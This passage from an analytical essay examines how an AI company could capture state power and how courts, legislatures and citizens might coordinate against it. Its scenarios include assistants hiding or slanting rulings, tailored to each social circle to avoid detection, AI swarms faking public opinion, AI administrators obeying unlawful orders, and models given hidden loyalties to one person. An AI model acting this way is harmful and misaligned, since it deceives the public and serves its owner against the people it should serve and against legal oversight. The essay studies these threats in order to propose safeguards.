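The argument also extends to a company, though Myerson does not apply it to one. Engineers hold shares, suppliers extend credit, and captured officials expect jobs later. If the company abolished the courts, all of them would have reason to doubt that it would keep its promises. If it keeps the courts open to reassure shareholders, those courts might also hear a case brought by a union.

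AI weakens this reason for restraint. Myerson notes that a leader who could freely replace his supporters would have no incentive to pay them, and a company can run more copies of an AI model whenever it has the computing power. Suppose, in the island example, that AI supplies the fighting strength of 25 captains at no cost, so the ruler needs only five human captains to match a rival with 30. Without those five, he would still win 43 percent of his battles, and his prospects on the eve of battle would be worth 238. If he accepted a strong court, five captains would trust him and his prospects would be worth 258. Without AI, he had to accept the court to gain anything. With AI, he might forgo the increase to avoid the risk of losing power to five dissatisfied captains.

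Researchers on AI risk have made related arguments without using Myerson's model. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that autocrats have needed supporters who could abandon or overthrow them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) notes that soldiers and police can refuse orders, and that automation weakens this check. How much the check weakens depends on which jobs still need people. A company with automated offices may still depend on outside investors, foreign chipmakers and human technicians.

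Myerson also gives a reason to keep institutions that does not depend on human labour. When two peasants claim the same ripe field, the ruler can settle the dispute without soldiers, just as a public ruling could for McAdams's two neighbours. As long as people recognise him as the person who decides, he can charge for these decisions, which are the source of the island's income.

An existing court already has this recognition, whereas a company's new tribunal would have to earn it. The company would therefore have reason to keep courts that settle disputes over land, debts and inheritance, but much less reason to keep a court that could rule against it. In many countries, though, the same courts hear both kinds of case, and openly removing cases against the company could itself become a signal for resistance.

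### The Second Bank of the United States

Private companies have held state-like power before. In 1816 Congress chartered the Second Bank of the United States for twenty years. Private investors owned four-fifths of the Bank, which held the federal government's deposits and issued notes that people could use to pay federal taxes. It also lent money to politicians and newspaper editors. Senator Daniel Webster, one of its chief defenders, was on retainer as its lawyer. The Supreme Court upheld the Bank in 1819, so its opponents could not rally around a ruling that it was unlawful.

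Opponents of the Second Bank of the United States could coordinate around the expiry date of its charter. The charter was due to end in 1836, but the Bank's president, Nicholas Biddle, applied for renewal in January 1832. His allies believed that President Andrew Jackson would not dare to veto it before that November's election. The bill passed the Senate by 28 votes to 20 and the House by 107 to 85. Jackson vetoed it in July, the Senate failed to override him, and he won re-election comfortably.

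The Bank's opponents disagreed about what should replace it. Many state bankers wanted the federal deposits for themselves, while "hard money" Democrats distrusted all banks' paper notes. The two groups would have struggled to write a banking law together, but they could all oppose the same bill. Jackson later moved the federal deposits to selected state banks, which gave those banks a stake in the outcome. Biddle responded by cutting loans, and the resulting hardship turned some business leaders against him. The Bank lost its federal charter in 1836, continued under a charter from Pennsylvania, and failed in 1841.

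Jackson's veto had legal force, so the case doesn't test an institution that can only coordinate. The Bank's defenders also thought Jackson was the one abusing his power. But the case does show the value of a law that expires. Majorities in both houses supported the Bank in 1832, so the same Congress would have left it in place if its charter had been permanent.

### The East India Company

The East India Company came closer to running a captured state. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces. The local ruler, the nawab, kept his title and for several years formally remained in charge of criminal justice, while the company controlled the revenue and the army. The company shared its gains with people in Britain who might otherwise have opposed it. In 1767 it agreed to pay the British government £400,000 a year, and many members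 of Parliament owned its stock. The company taxed Bengalis even during a famine in 1769–70 that may have killed millions.

Parliament's first major intervention followed a financial crisis. In 1772 the company ran short of cash and asked the government for help. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act of 1773, which created a governor-general and council in Bengal, provided for a supreme court in Calcutta, and required the directors to show ministers their correspondence from India. The company's need for money gave Parliament leverage it had lacked when business was good.

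In 1783 Charles James Fox proposed putting the East India Company under commissioners named by Parliament. The company campaigned against the bill, and the House of Lords rejected it after George III let peers know that he would regard its supporters as enemies. William Pitt's more limited India Act of 1784 created a government board to supervise the company's political and military affairs, but left the directors in control of trade and most appointments, which they used to reward their friends.

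Unlike those two acts, later reforms depended on an expiring charter. In 1793 Parliament renewed the company's privileges for twenty years. As the term ran out, merchants in ports such as Liverpool and Glasgow demanded the right to trade with India, and evangelical Christians sent hundreds of petitions asking Parliament to admit missionaries. The two movements had little in common besides the expiry date. In 1813 Parliament opened most of the trade with India to other merchants and allowed missionaries to apply for entry. At the next renewal, in 1833, it ended the company's commercial business.

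The renewals did much less for the people the company ruled. Fixed renewal dates brought together opponents who already had some influence in London, and the reforms mostly served them. Bengali taxpayers had no vote in Parliament, and merchants who had gained access to India had little reason to keep fighting for them. The company went on governing much of India until 1858, when the Crown took over after a large rebellion.

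### A company without a charter

Both companies depended on privileges that a legislature could let lapse. An AI company can incorporate under ordinary company law, which usually sets no expiry date, and it needs no legislative vote to stay in business. Its government contracts do expire, but at different times and in different departments, and captured officials can renew them one by one.

New York's RAISE Act has a requirement that slightly resembles a charter. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew at least every two years by filing information and paying its share of the office's costs. But legislators do not vote on whether the developer may continue operating, so its opponents have no bill to defeat when the statement is due for renewal.

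A legislature could create such a date by making permission to operate the most powerful models expire unless it voted to renew it. The company's opponents would then need only enough votes to block a bill, as the Bank's did, rather than a majority to pass one. The legislature would have to act before the company captured it, and the company could still try to buy the renewal vote.

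## When people learn of a breach through the company's AI

The Second Bank of the United States lent money to newspaper editors, but its opponents could still print their own newspapers. An AI company would have more control over the news than the Bank had if most people heard about court rulings from its assistant. Economists' *regime-change game* helps show how that could affect resistance, because it separates what people know about a dominant actor from what they know about one another.

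### The regime-change game

In the game, many citizens each decide whether to attack a regime. "Attack" stands for any resistance that involves a sacrifice, such as joining a strike. The regime falls if the share of citizens who attack reaches θ, the regime's strength. An attacker gives up t, a number between 0 and 1, and gains 1 if the regime falls. People who stay home get 0 either way, so the game leaves out free riding. Attacking is worthwhile if the chance of success is greater than t.

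Suppose the regime's strength, θ, is common knowledge and lies between 0 and 1. If everyone attacks, the regime falls and nobody regrets attacking. If nobody else attacks, a lone attacker loses t. Both outcomes are equilibria, so an attack can succeed at any strength below 1. A dominant actor that could withstand six groups out of ten but not seven has a strength of 0.7, so it could fall.

Now suppose each citizen has only a private estimate of θ, with a small error. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993 that such errors can leave a coordination game with a single equilibrium, and Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied the result to currency crises in 1998. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (Lukyanov and Makhmudova, 2025) gives equations for a protest. Its model includes partisans who always attack, except in the simplest version.

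Citizens attack if their estimate is below a cutoff x\*, and the regime falls if its strength is below θ\*. The errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. A citizen whose estimate is exactly x\* is indifferent, so for her the chance that the regime falls must equal the cost:

Φ((θ\* − x\*)/σ) = t

A regime with strength exactly θ\* faces just enough attackers to bring it down:

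θ\* = Φ((x\* − θ\*)/σ)

The terms inside Φ differ only in sign, and Φ(−z) equals 1 − Φ(z), so θ\* = 1 − t. If attacking costs t = 0.6, only regimes with strength below 0.4 fall.

The answer does not depend on the size of the error. Suppose the true strength is 0.7 and σ is 0.02, so that nearly everyone's estimate is between 0.65 and 0.75. Everyone knows that an attack by 80 percent of citizens would succeed, yet almost nobody attacks.

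This happens because doubt spreads from people with high estimates to people with lower ones. Someone who thinks the regime's strength is slightly above 1 stays home, because even a unanimous attack would fail. Someone who puts it just below 1 knows that many others have higher estimates and will stay home, and that a regime that strong can survive if even a few people stay home. So she stays home too, which discourages people with slightly lower estimates, and this continues down to the cutoff of 0.4. A citizen at the cutoff has no idea how her estimate ranks among the others, so she sees a 60 percent chance that at least 40 percent of people have lower estimates and will attack, which is just enough to cover her cost of 0.6.

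A precise public signal about θ can bring back the other outcome. Morris and Shin studied this effect, and Christian Hellwig showed in 2002 how it depends on the precision of public and private information. In this version of the game, two stable outcomes become possible for some values of the public signal when

2.5 × (public error)² < private error

where 2.5 is roughly the square root of 2π. If private estimates have a typical error of 0.1, a public report with an error of just under 0.2 is enough. The report can be less accurate than what each citizen already knows, because people also use it to predict one another.

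Suppose both errors are 0.1 and the report puts the regime's strength at 0.7. In one equilibrium, almost any regime with a strength below 1 falls. In the other, hardly any regime falls, though many would have fallen if people had only private estimates. A public signal can therefore enable resistance, but it can also discourage it, as when a ruler wins an election overwhelmingly.

### A ruling that reaches 90 percent of people

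A court ruling seldom measures a dominant actor's strength, but if people already share a rough idea of that strength, the ruling can serve as a focal point for the equilibrium in which everyone attacks. Applying this to an AI assistant is an inference, since neither Hellwig nor Morris and Shin had one in mind.

Suppose the company's strength is 0.7, each attacker gives up 0.6, and people plan to resist if a court condemns the company. The ruling reaches 90 percent of them. If it came by loudspeaker, everyone who heard it could expect a successful attack. But each person hears it from a personal assistant and doesn't know how many others were told. Before the ruling, people thought there was a 10 percent chance that the company would let such news reach 90 percent of the population and a 90 percent chance that only 10 percent would be allowed to hear it.

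Hearing the news is evidence that it has spread widely. Someone who hears it raises her estimate of the chance of wide coverage from 10 to 50 percent, but she will resist only if that chance is above 60 percent. Everyone else who heard makes the same calculation, so nobody resists. They would have resisted if their initial estimate had been above one in seven.

Even someone who is 80 percent sure that most people know about the ruling will stay home if she thinks the others are only 50 percent sure.

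The company could also keep people from learning of the ruling at all, by having its assistant decline to discuss the case or leave it out of the morning summary. DeepSeek's Chinese chatbot, for instance, has refused to answer questions about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. In the example of the company, resistance would fail if more than 30 percent of the population did not learn of the ruling, because the rest would be too few to win even if each were certain that the others would resist.

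When the assistant slants its framing, everyone hears about the ruling but gets a misleading account of it. The assistant might call it a technical finding about paperwork, or tell a union that it concerns only shareholders and tell shareholders that it concerns only the union. Lukyanov and Makhmudova model propaganda as an amount added to everyone's estimate of the regime's strength. If people take the estimates at face value and σ is 0.02, adding 0.1 means that the regime falls only when its strength is below about 0.3, instead of 0.4.

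People who knew the exact slant could correct for it, as voters could with a known amount of electoral fraud. If they suspect a slant but disagree about its size, each person has to guess and is unsure how others have read the ruling. Lukyanov and Makhmudova also find that a regime on the brink of collapse refrains from propaganda. This result depends on the regime being indifferent between staying and leaving at that point, which would not be true of executives who expected to go to prison if they left.

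### Evidence on social media and protest

Ova (2026), in *Crisis without Collapse*, argues that personalised feeds have already turned protest into a coordination game with only private signals. City squares, single-channel broadcasting and the Friday prayer networks of Iran's revolution let people see what others were seeing, whereas someone scrolling through a feed cannot tell who else has seen the same posts. *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from simulated conversations, in which online settings tend to fragment what people know they have in common.

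The main weakness of Ova's argument is that it assumes its conclusion. The model contains no public signal of discontent under personalised media, so the absence of protest follows directly. Ova acknowledges that a crowd is itself a public signal and that people can learn from failed attacks, which can restore several equilibria. Viral posts also make individual acts of protest more visible, though they do not show how many people have seen them.

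Studies have found that connectivity increases protest. Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova studied VK, Russia's dominant social network, during the protests of 2011. They relied on the network's early spread through the home towns of people who had studied with its founder. A 10 percent increase in VK's penetration raised the number of protesters by about 19 percent. In Africa, Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei found that mobile phone coverage increased mobilisation during economic downturns.

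Ova replies that connectivity and curation differ. A phone makes it easier to find out what others are doing, while a personalised feed can take away events that everyone would otherwise see. Another finding from Russia fits this distinction. Cities whose users were divided between VK and Facebook had fewer protests, which suggests that it mattered whether people shared a platform, not only whether they were online.

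These studies cannot isolate how people respond to news that others will turn out, because the same networks also spread grievances and meeting times. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, isolated this effect among more than 1,200 students in Hong Kong. They asked the students whether they planned to join the annual 1 July march and what they expected their classmates to do. The day before the march, they told a random subset how many of their classmates planned to go.

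Students who had underestimated how many classmates planned to attend came to expect a larger march and became less likely to go. The opposite was true of students who had overestimated the number. On average, then, these students treated others' participation as a reason to stay home.

The result is a serious problem for models in which a bigger crowd always draws more people. But Cantoni and colleagues caution that the march belonged to a long-running movement in a city that then protected basic rights of association. They think people may respond differently to a single protest that will either topple a dictator or end in a crackdown. The students also received the figures individually, so the experiment tested the effect of expected turnout rather than the effect of common knowledge.

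*Similarity of Information and Collective Action* (Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar, 2026) explains how both kinds of result can be right. Similar information helps people coordinate, but it also helps them predict when others will do the work for them. In an example adapted from the paper, two people each decide whether to work on a project. Each gains 1 if it succeeds, whether or not she worked, and loses 0.5 if she works. The project is certain to succeed if both work, and succeeds with probability q if only one does.

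A person works only after seeing evidence that the project is worthwhile. Suppose she has seen it and thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the other person has too. If their information becomes more similar, that chance rises to 70 percent. Her effort adds 1 − q to the chance of success if the other person works, and q if the other person doesn't. The table shows how much her effort adds on average.

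| | 40% chance the other has seen the evidence | 70% chance the other has seen the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One worker is seldom enough (q = 0.2) | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| One worker is usually enough (q = 0.8) | 0.56 | 0.38 |

Since working subtracts 0.5 from her payoff, more similar information makes her willing to work when the task is hard but not when it is easy. In a larger model, Basak and colleagues find that shared information tends to increase participation against regimes that only a large crowd can topple, but can reduce it against weak ones. Strong authoritarian governments therefore gain more from restricting the press, while weaker ones may face larger protests if they try.

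An experiment in *Algorithm-Driven Information Similarity and Collective Action* (2026) confirmed the main prediction. Participants decided whether to pay to report harmful content, which was removed only if enough people reported it. Giving participants more similar information cut reporting by 17 percentage points when few reports were needed and raised it by 34 points when many were needed.

Only a large coalition can defeat a dominant actor, so shared information should usually help the actor's opponents. A dominant AI company would therefore have reason to limit the information people see in common, and to do so quietly, because a visible restriction can itself unite people. In September 2025, Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms, including Facebook and WhatsApp. Large protests followed within days, and the prime minister resigned after police killed at least 19 people.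 Anger over corruption had already been building, but the ban gave millions of people the same grievance at the same time.

### How people use assistants for news

Few people depend on AI assistants for news today. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that weekly use for news rose from 7 to 10 percent in a year, but only 1 percent of people called AI their main source. Use was 17 percent in the youngest age group and 5 percent in the oldest. These figures cover standalone chatbots, and many more people see AI-written answers above their search results.

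These figures may understate how much assistants influence the way people interpret news. Among people who use chatbots for news, 42 percent ask follow-up questions and 33 percent ask whether a source is reliable. So someone who reads about a ruling in a newspaper might ask the company's assistant whether the newspaper is reliable. According to the Reuters Institute, 44 percent of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17 percent of non-users.

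AI assistants' answers about the news still contain many errors. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that assistants misrepresented the news in 45 percent of cases in a study by 22 public broadcasters. According to the EBU (2025), the broadcasters' association behind the study, 20 percent of responses had major accuracy problems, and 76 percent of Google Gemini's responses had significant problems of some kind. The BBC/EBU toolkit that accompanied the study lists refusals to answer legitimate news questions and answers that change with the wording of the prompt among the problems.

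More recent tests had mixed results. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims in the news more than 28 percent of the time. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. The reporter, Huo Jingnan, found that chatbots mostly debunked the stories, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

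According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), an October 2026 study of questions from American voters found that 13.9 percent of chatbot answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9 percent of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, and ChatGPT one time in ten.

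Such errors matter for coordination because they give people a reason to doubt that others received the same answer. They do not show that the developers intended to mislead anyone, but they let a company that does intend to mislead pass off a deliberate omission as an ordinary mistake.

### Persuasion and political changes by owners

Experiments show that conversations with AI can change political views. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it as much as 51 percent more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

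In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues ran experiments around real elections. Before the 2024 US election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Effects among opposition voters in Canada and Poland were around 10 points.

The participants in these experiments had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics, and the conversations did not compete with friends and newspapers as they would in ordinary life. The experiments also measured support for candidates and policies rather than beliefs about what other people would do. A company could prevent resistance without changing people's opinions of it if it persuaded them that hardly anyone else planned to act.

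Owners have already changed their chatbots' political answers. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, which xAI attributed to an unauthorised change. In July, after Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. The New York Times reported that a day later Grok named low birth rates instead.

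People discovered these changes quickly, partly because Grok posts many of its replies publicly on the social network X, where thousands of users could compare them. A change to a private assistant's answers about one court case would be much harder to notice.

### Swarms that imitate a crowd

A company could also deploy AI that poses as members of the public. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) describe groups of AI agents that keep persistent identities, join online communities and vary what they write while pursuing a shared goal. They warn that such swarms could give the false impression that most people agree.

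A swarm can greatly change people's expectations without changing anyone's own opinion. Suppose 70 percent of people who post about the company oppose it, and a swarm then doubles the total number of posts by adding ones in its favour, so that visible opposition falls to 35 percent. A reader who trusts the posts would conclude that a strike needing 70 percent support is hopeless. A reader who suspects a swarm can no longer tell from the posts how many people oppose the company, so exposing the swarm does not fully repair the damage. A swarm could also announce a strike that no real group intends to join, luring committed opponents into acting alone.

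There is still little evidence for such effects. Schroeder and colleagues present the harms as conditional, and note that Russia's human-run Twitter operation in 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. One percent of users saw 70 percent of its content. The paper argues that AI removes some of the limits of such operations, but does not measure how much difference this makes.

### What the company can read

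People who distrust public posts can send private messages instead, but this may not help if the company can read them. In Cason and Mui's experiments, the leaders read such messages when choosing whom to rob.

Conversations with an assistant may reveal more than the messages would. Users might ask it whether a strike is legal, have it draft a leaflet, or upload notes from a meeting. Encryption can protect a message on its way between two phones, but an assistant needs the readable text to summarise the conversation. In 2025, Meta announced a system that summarises WhatsApp messages on hardware that it says even Meta cannot look into. Without such protection, the text may pass through the AI company's servers. Deleting a conversation may not erase it. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones users had deleted, as evidence in a copyright case.

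If the company could read these conversations, it could estimate how many people would resist and identify the groups that others were waiting for. It could then pay or threaten only those groups. It might also abandon a planned transgression after learning that it would provoke too much resistance. Surveillance can therefore make a limit more effective when opponents are strong, but it also helps the company find transgressions that will not unite them.

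Secrecy also makes it harder for people to coordinate. *Information Security in Small-Scale Protests* (2026) studied Ugandans protesting against the East African Crude Oil Pipeline. The protesters passed on plans through chains of contacts, often on WhatsApp because most of them had it. They had no collective security practices, and each person decided how to protect information. Some received the same news from several people, which could reassure them that it had spread. But a person at the end of a chain would struggle to know how many others it had reached.

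In theory, private confirmations can never fully replace a public announcement. Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989 that two players exchanging messages over an unreliable channel may not risk acting together, however many confirmations they send, because whoever sent the last message can't know whether it arrived. People usually require less certainty than this, but a large movement would need many private exchanges, which would give the company more chances to intercept one.

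### One answer for everyone

The fears about personalisation may be misplaced if one assistant dominates. If everyone in the country asks it about a ruling and gets the same answer, the assistant works much like a national broadcaster. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) cites research showing that language models often give very similar answers to open-ended questions, both when one model is asked repeatedly and when different models are compared.

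*Similarity of Information in Games* (2026) gives the 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank as an example of shared information leading to joint action. Depositors saw the same alarming posts on Twitter and withdrew their money. But the paper shows that making people's information more correlated does not always make a larger run possible. For that, someone who has seen a warning must think it more likely that others have seen it too. Similarly, an assistant's uniform answers create common knowledge only if users believe that everyone gets the same answer.

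A dominant company would therefore face an awkward choice about how its AI answers questions about the ruling. If the AI told everyone the truth, it would publicise the ruling. If it gave everyone the same false answer, and the judges or the winning party exposed it, the public would have a new grievance. Giving different people different answers would keep the ruling from becoming common knowledge, but people could discover the difference by comparing the answers on their phones.

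Suppose the assistant hides the ruling from a random 10 percent of users. Two friends who compare answers will find a discrepancy 18 percent of the time, and ten friends will 65 percent of the time. The company could reduce this risk by giving everyone in a social circle the same version. People also rarely compare answers, and they may blame a discrepancy on the ordinary errors that assistants make.

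The company might also want the public to have some honest news. In *Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup*, Boleslavsky, Shadmehr and Sonin argue that a free press can protect a ruler from his own allies, because citizens who learn that he is good may protest to restore him after a coup. In 1964, Nikita Khrushchev's rivals had secured their position before the Soviet public learned that he had lost power. In 1991, when the press was freer, protests began on the first evening of the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, and the coup failed. By the same logic, a chief executive who feared a boardroom revolt or disloyal officials might tolerate independent reporting. This would not protect a reporter whose story helped only the company's opponents.

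Other channels would probably remain. A rival's assistant can contradict the dominant one, and chatbots differ widely in accuracy on voting questions, so they do not all make the same mistakes. A person who runs an open model on her own computer does not have to accept the company's later changes to it, though the model still needs an outside source for recent rulings. The 1 percent figure for people who rely mainly on AI means that nearly everyone has another main source of news for now. A captured state could ban rival assistants or close newspapers, but this would be a public event, like Nepal's ban.

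People in the street can see one another without asking an AI assistant. Meeting in person may also have lasting effects. For *Persistent Political Engagement* (2020), Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues gave Hong Kong students an indirect incentive to attend a protest. Students who went because of the incentive were more likely to attend another protest a year later, although their political beliefs had not changed.

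But personal contacts are an imperfect substitute for a public signal. *A Model of Protests, Revolution, and Information* (Barbera and Jackson 2019) shows that talking to acquaintances can help or hurt an uprising. People tend to know others who share their views, so they learn less from them about what the rest of the country thinks.

The broadcast argument is therefore strongest when users can check that they all got the same answer and can also look elsewhere. At today's levels of use, a company that used its assistant to hide a ruling would probably fail to keep it from the public. If most people came to rely on one private assistant for both news and advice about which news to trust, the threat to common knowledge would be much greater, even if most people still heard about the ruling.

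### Which safeguards address which failure

The table lists a possible safeguard for each failure separately, because accurate answers alone would not restore common knowledge and encrypted messages would not correct a false summary.

| Failure | Safeguard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant omits the ruling | Courts publish rulings directly, and people can use rival assistants and newspapers | People may not look elsewhere |
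| It slants the ruling | It shows the court's own summary and links to the full text, while outsiders test its answers | Users may read only the assistant's comments |
| People doubt that others were told | Every phone receives an identical notice at the same time | Officials may control the alert system |
| Swarms imitate public opinion | Platforms look for coordinated accounts, and groups organise counts in person | Detectors may mistake real movements for swarms |
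| The company reads private plans | Messages stay encrypted, and any AI that processes them runs on the user's device | The company may still see who contacts whom |

Mobile networks in many countries can send an emergency alert to every phone in an area. A legislature could let a constitutional court use this system to announce a final judgment against the government or a company that dominates the news. These notices would need to be short and rare, or people would stop reading them. Recipients would know that their neighbours had received the same words, which even an honest personal AI assistant could not guarantee.

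Outside testing is the most practical check on omissions and slanted answers. The public broadcasters behind the 2025 study want regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity and say continuing independent monitoring is essential, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*. Schroeder and colleagues also recommend constant monitoring for swarms, with public audits. They warn that governments could misuse such powers to punish platforms selectively. In a captured state, the monitors would therefore need funding and legal protection from outside that state.

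Auditors can detect a large distortion with a small test. If an assistant normally gets 14 percent of news questions wrong, but gets 30 percent wrong when the questions are about rulings against the company, 100 independent questions about those rulings would usually reveal the difference. The auditors would have to ask through the accounts of ordinary users in different places and political groups, because the company could give accurate answers to any auditors' accounts it recognised and continue to mislead everyone else.

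## When the company's AI runs the administration

Even when everyone has heard about a court ruling, an official still has to act on it by releasing the prisoner, resuming the pension or refusing the next unlawful order, much as many South Korean soldiers held back on the night of martial law. If the company's AI assessed taxes, issued permits and paid benefits, fewer people would be able to act on rulings, and courts might need the company's help to enforce rulings against it.

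### Officials as players in the game

Economists often explain obedience to the law by the threat of a fine. In this account, a mine owner defies a ban on mining if his profit is greater than the fine multiplied by the chance that the police catch him. The economist Kaushik Basu objects that this calculation assumes the police and courts will enforce the law. According to *The Amartya Sen Lecture 2015* (Mukhopadhyay, 2015), Basu asked why a new law should change anyone's behaviour when it is only ink on paper. The mine owner will keep mining if police and judges carry on as before.

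Basu therefore adds an enforcer to a game between two citizens. Each citizen can cooperate or defect, and the enforcer can fine defectors or look away. The table lists the payoffs in the order first citizen, second citizen, enforcer.

| What the citizens do | Enforcer looks away | Enforcer fines defectors |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 7, 7, 0 | 7, 7, 1 |
| Only the first defects | 8, 1, 2 | 6, 1, 1 |
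| Only the second defects | 1, 8, 2 | 1, 6, 1 |
| Both defect | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 1 |

The game has two equilibria. In one, both citizens defect and the enforcer doesn't punish them. In the other, both cooperate, and the enforcer would fine them if they didn't. A new law doesn't change the payoffs, but it can move all three players to the second equilibrium by changing what they expect of one another. The law is a focal point for officials as well as citizens. Basu thinks dictatorship rests on expectations too. In ThePrint's *Why so many Indian laws look good on paper but languish*, he cites David Hume's 1742 observation that a tyrant has little reach "as a single man" and depends on what people believe about one another.

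Odorović (2020), in a review of Basu's book *The Republic of Beliefs*, finds the enforcer's motives unconvincing. The enforcer gets a payoff of 2 by ignoring universal defection and only 1 by enforcing the law. If he enforces it because a superior would otherwise punish him, the payoff table should include that punishment, and it is hard to see why the superior would impose it without a law. Basu partly answers this by adding a magistrate who judges the police officer, but the magistrate also needs a motive. Levinson described this same regress, and the coordination argument's answer is that officials' expectations support one another.

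Basu complained that economists treat officials as robots who automatically do what the law asks. A company could now replace officials with software that follows the company's settings instead of the statute. If the software never fined defectors, each citizen would do better by defecting whatever the other did, and only the bad equilibrium would remain, while if it always fined them, only the good one would. With only one equilibrium in either case, the law could not affect which one citizens reached. That would depend on whoever configured the software. Basu did not discuss this case, but it follows from his payoffs.

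### The official who expects the law to return

An official who receives an unlawful order has to guess how long the lawbreaking will last. Naqvi, Neumärker and Pech (2018), in *Consolidated Democracy, Constitutional Stability, and the Rule of Law*, built a model around this guess. Under the rule of law, a lawful government does not enforce its predecessor's unlawful orders, so it will not punish officials who refused them. An official therefore has to fear punishment only if the lawbreaking continues. She refuses when

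η ≥ (1 − P)S

where η is how much she values refusing an unlawful order, S is the punishment for doing so, and P is the chance she sees of a return to legality.

Suppose S is 1 and officials' values of η are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then 30 percent of them refuse if they all see a 30 percent chance of a return to legality, and 80 percent refuse if they all see an 80 percent chance.

The government sees how many officials refuse before deciding whether to persist. Suppose it gains 4 by persisting but loses 10 from punishing the refusers if everyone refuses, and proportionately less if fewer do. Leaving aside the later periods in the full model, the government persists if fewer than 40 percent refuse. Officials all refuse if they are sure it will give way, and none refuse if they are sure it will persist, so either expectation proves correct.

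Naqvi and colleagues remove this ambiguity the same way the regime-change game does, by giving each official a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the government's gain. When a government is on the borderline between persisting and giving way, officials' estimates of P are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and in this example half the officials refuse. Punishing them would lower the government's payoff by 5, so a government that gains only 4 gives way. A government that foresees this is more reluctant to break the law, provided its gain is uncertain enough that it might later want to retreat.

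A court without its own police can help such officials, because its ruling identifies the orders that a later lawful government would disown. The model assumes that everyone recognises the violation and that the country would return to its old constitution, rather than to one the government had amended. Naqvi and colleagues doubt that officials in Weimar Germany expected such a return, since many probably saw authoritarian government as natural. Officials who regarded the company's control as permanent would likewise have little reason to refuse orders.

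### Fewer people who can refuse

Suppose AI does 30 percent of the officials' work and carries out every order. At the borderline, half of the remaining officials still refuse, but they do only 35 percent of the work, so the government loses 3.5 by punishing them. A government that gains 4 now persists. It persists whenever AI does more than 20 percent of the work, even though just above that share it would still lose about 8 if all the remaining officials refused. Each official has less reason to expect the government to give way, so fewer refuse.

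This extension of the model is an inference, and the real effect would depend on which jobs AI took over. A thousand clerks would achieve little by refusing to work if AI could do their work the same day, but a few technicians whom nobody could replace might stop a whole ministry.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that sufficiently advanced AI could replace soldiers and workers as well as officials. Its authors worry that leaders could make AI systems loyal to one person, hide such loyalties inside systems that seem to serve the public, or keep the most powerful systems to themselves. Hidden loyalties are most relevant to a company that supplies a state. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that the company's chief executive might never need to seize a radio station, because the government's systems could ignore some orders and accept others.

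When people refuse an order, they also alert others to it. Davidson and colleagues mention the Saturday Night Massacre of October 1973, when President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned, his deputy also refused, and a third official carried out the order. The refusals did not save the prosecutor's job, but they made the order a national scandal, and the House of Representatives soon opened an impeachment inquiry. An obedient AI system would have dismissed the prosecutor without any resignations to alert the public.

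Replacing many people with copies of one model also makes it more likely that they all respond to an order the same way. If 100 officials each have an independent 5 percent chance of refusing and exposing an order, the chance that at least one does is 99.4 percent. If 100 copies of a model with the same 5 percent chance all behave alike, the chance that any of them does is still 5 percent. Using three independently built models would raise it to about 14 percent. Davidson and colleagues recommend buying military AI from several independent suppliers, mainly to protect against hidden loyalties.

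In one scenario, most of a country's officers rely on the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it to tell all of them at once that a coup has broad support and has effectively succeeded. This false public signal leads officers who would have resisted to stand aside because they expect the others to do so. The company that built the adviser could send the same message without hacking it.

Some abuses would not require an unlawful order. Davidson and colleagues note that governments often have legal powers they lack the staff to use fully. With cheap AI, an administration could check all of its critics' permits and tax returns while leaving its supporters alone. Each check might be lawful, and only a comparison of thousands of cases would reveal the pattern.

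### Decisions with no identifiable author

A letter rejecting a permit usually carries the name of the clerk who made the decision. If the company's AI makes it instead, the minister can blame the system, and the company can reply that the ministry set the policy. *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that people can question a human official, but that an AI decision may be too complex for them to review without more AI. People who agree that they were wronged may then disagree about whom to resist.

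A law can settle who is responsible for an AI's decisions. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, put a virtual assistant called Diella in charge of public procurement. Diella ran on an OpenAI model that Microsoft hosted. A presidential decree made Rama responsible for Diella, so Albanians at least knew whom to hold to account.

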